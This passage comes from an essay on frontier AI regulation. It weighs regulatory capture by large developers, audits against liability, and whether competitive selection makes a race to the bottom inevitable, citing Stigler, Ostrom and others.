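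In September, Sacks had told the companies to stop pretending that they needed to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) argues that liability would be fairer to start-ups than audits because its cost rises with the harm a product does. (The columnist says Anthropic's Claude wrote nearly all of the piece.) The costs do differ in this way, but liability is a weak deterrent for a start-up that could not pay for a disaster.

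People who want more regulation share some of this suspicion. *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (Noah, 2026) argues that Anthropic and OpenAI should not write the rules. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow.

The idea of regulatory capture comes from economics, where George Stigler developed it in 1971. Thinking in terms of selection points to another harm besides the usual ones of higher prices and less competition. If new developers cannot afford to comply with regulations, researchers who disagree with their employer will find it harder to leave and start a more careful company. Anthropic began this way, and high fixed compliance costs in 2021 might have stopped it.

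This is a reason to change the plan's design rather than reject it. A law could apply only to the most capable models, or charge for audits in proportion to a developer's spending on computing power. The first option would exempt most of the small models that Sacks is concerned about, although VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models, because users can download some of them and remove their safeguards. The proposed wait would mainly affect the leaders, since it would apply only to a company with a much stronger model.

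This doesn't settle whether Amodei's motives are good, because a company can sincerely want a rule that also helps it. A better test would be whether the large developers would still support a version that cost them proportionally more than it cost their smaller rivals. Framing the problem as multilevel selection doesn't make that test easier or change the case for assessments, outside tests or a wait.

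### Does selection make bad outcomes inevitable?

Critics of selection language can object that it makes a race to the bottom sound like a law of nature. Executives could then excuse a hurried release by saying that a more reckless company would otherwise have replaced them. Karpf insists that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable", because regulation changes which uses of a technology are profitable. Amodei also rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster.

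The excuse could even help cause the race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, when the danger is moderate, a firm that believes racing is inevitable will race, which gives its rivals good reason to race too.

A selectionist can reply that selection favours a practice only under particular conditions, many of which people can change. Muir's hens laid more eggs when he bred from the best groups, and accuracy in the simulated market for arithmetic answers rose when the experimenters fined mistakes. Anyone who claims that competition selects for carelessness should therefore describe what competition currently rewards, so that a regulator knows what to change.

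The reply is weaker when nobody has both the power and the motive to change the conditions. Muir controlled the conditions in which his hens were bred, whereas AI developers can lobby governments, and governments also compete with one another.

Economists have also made bad outcomes sound inevitable. Many believed that people who shared a pasture or a fishery would ruin it unless the state took control or divided it into private property. Ostrom showed that some communities had managed such resources for centuries without either.
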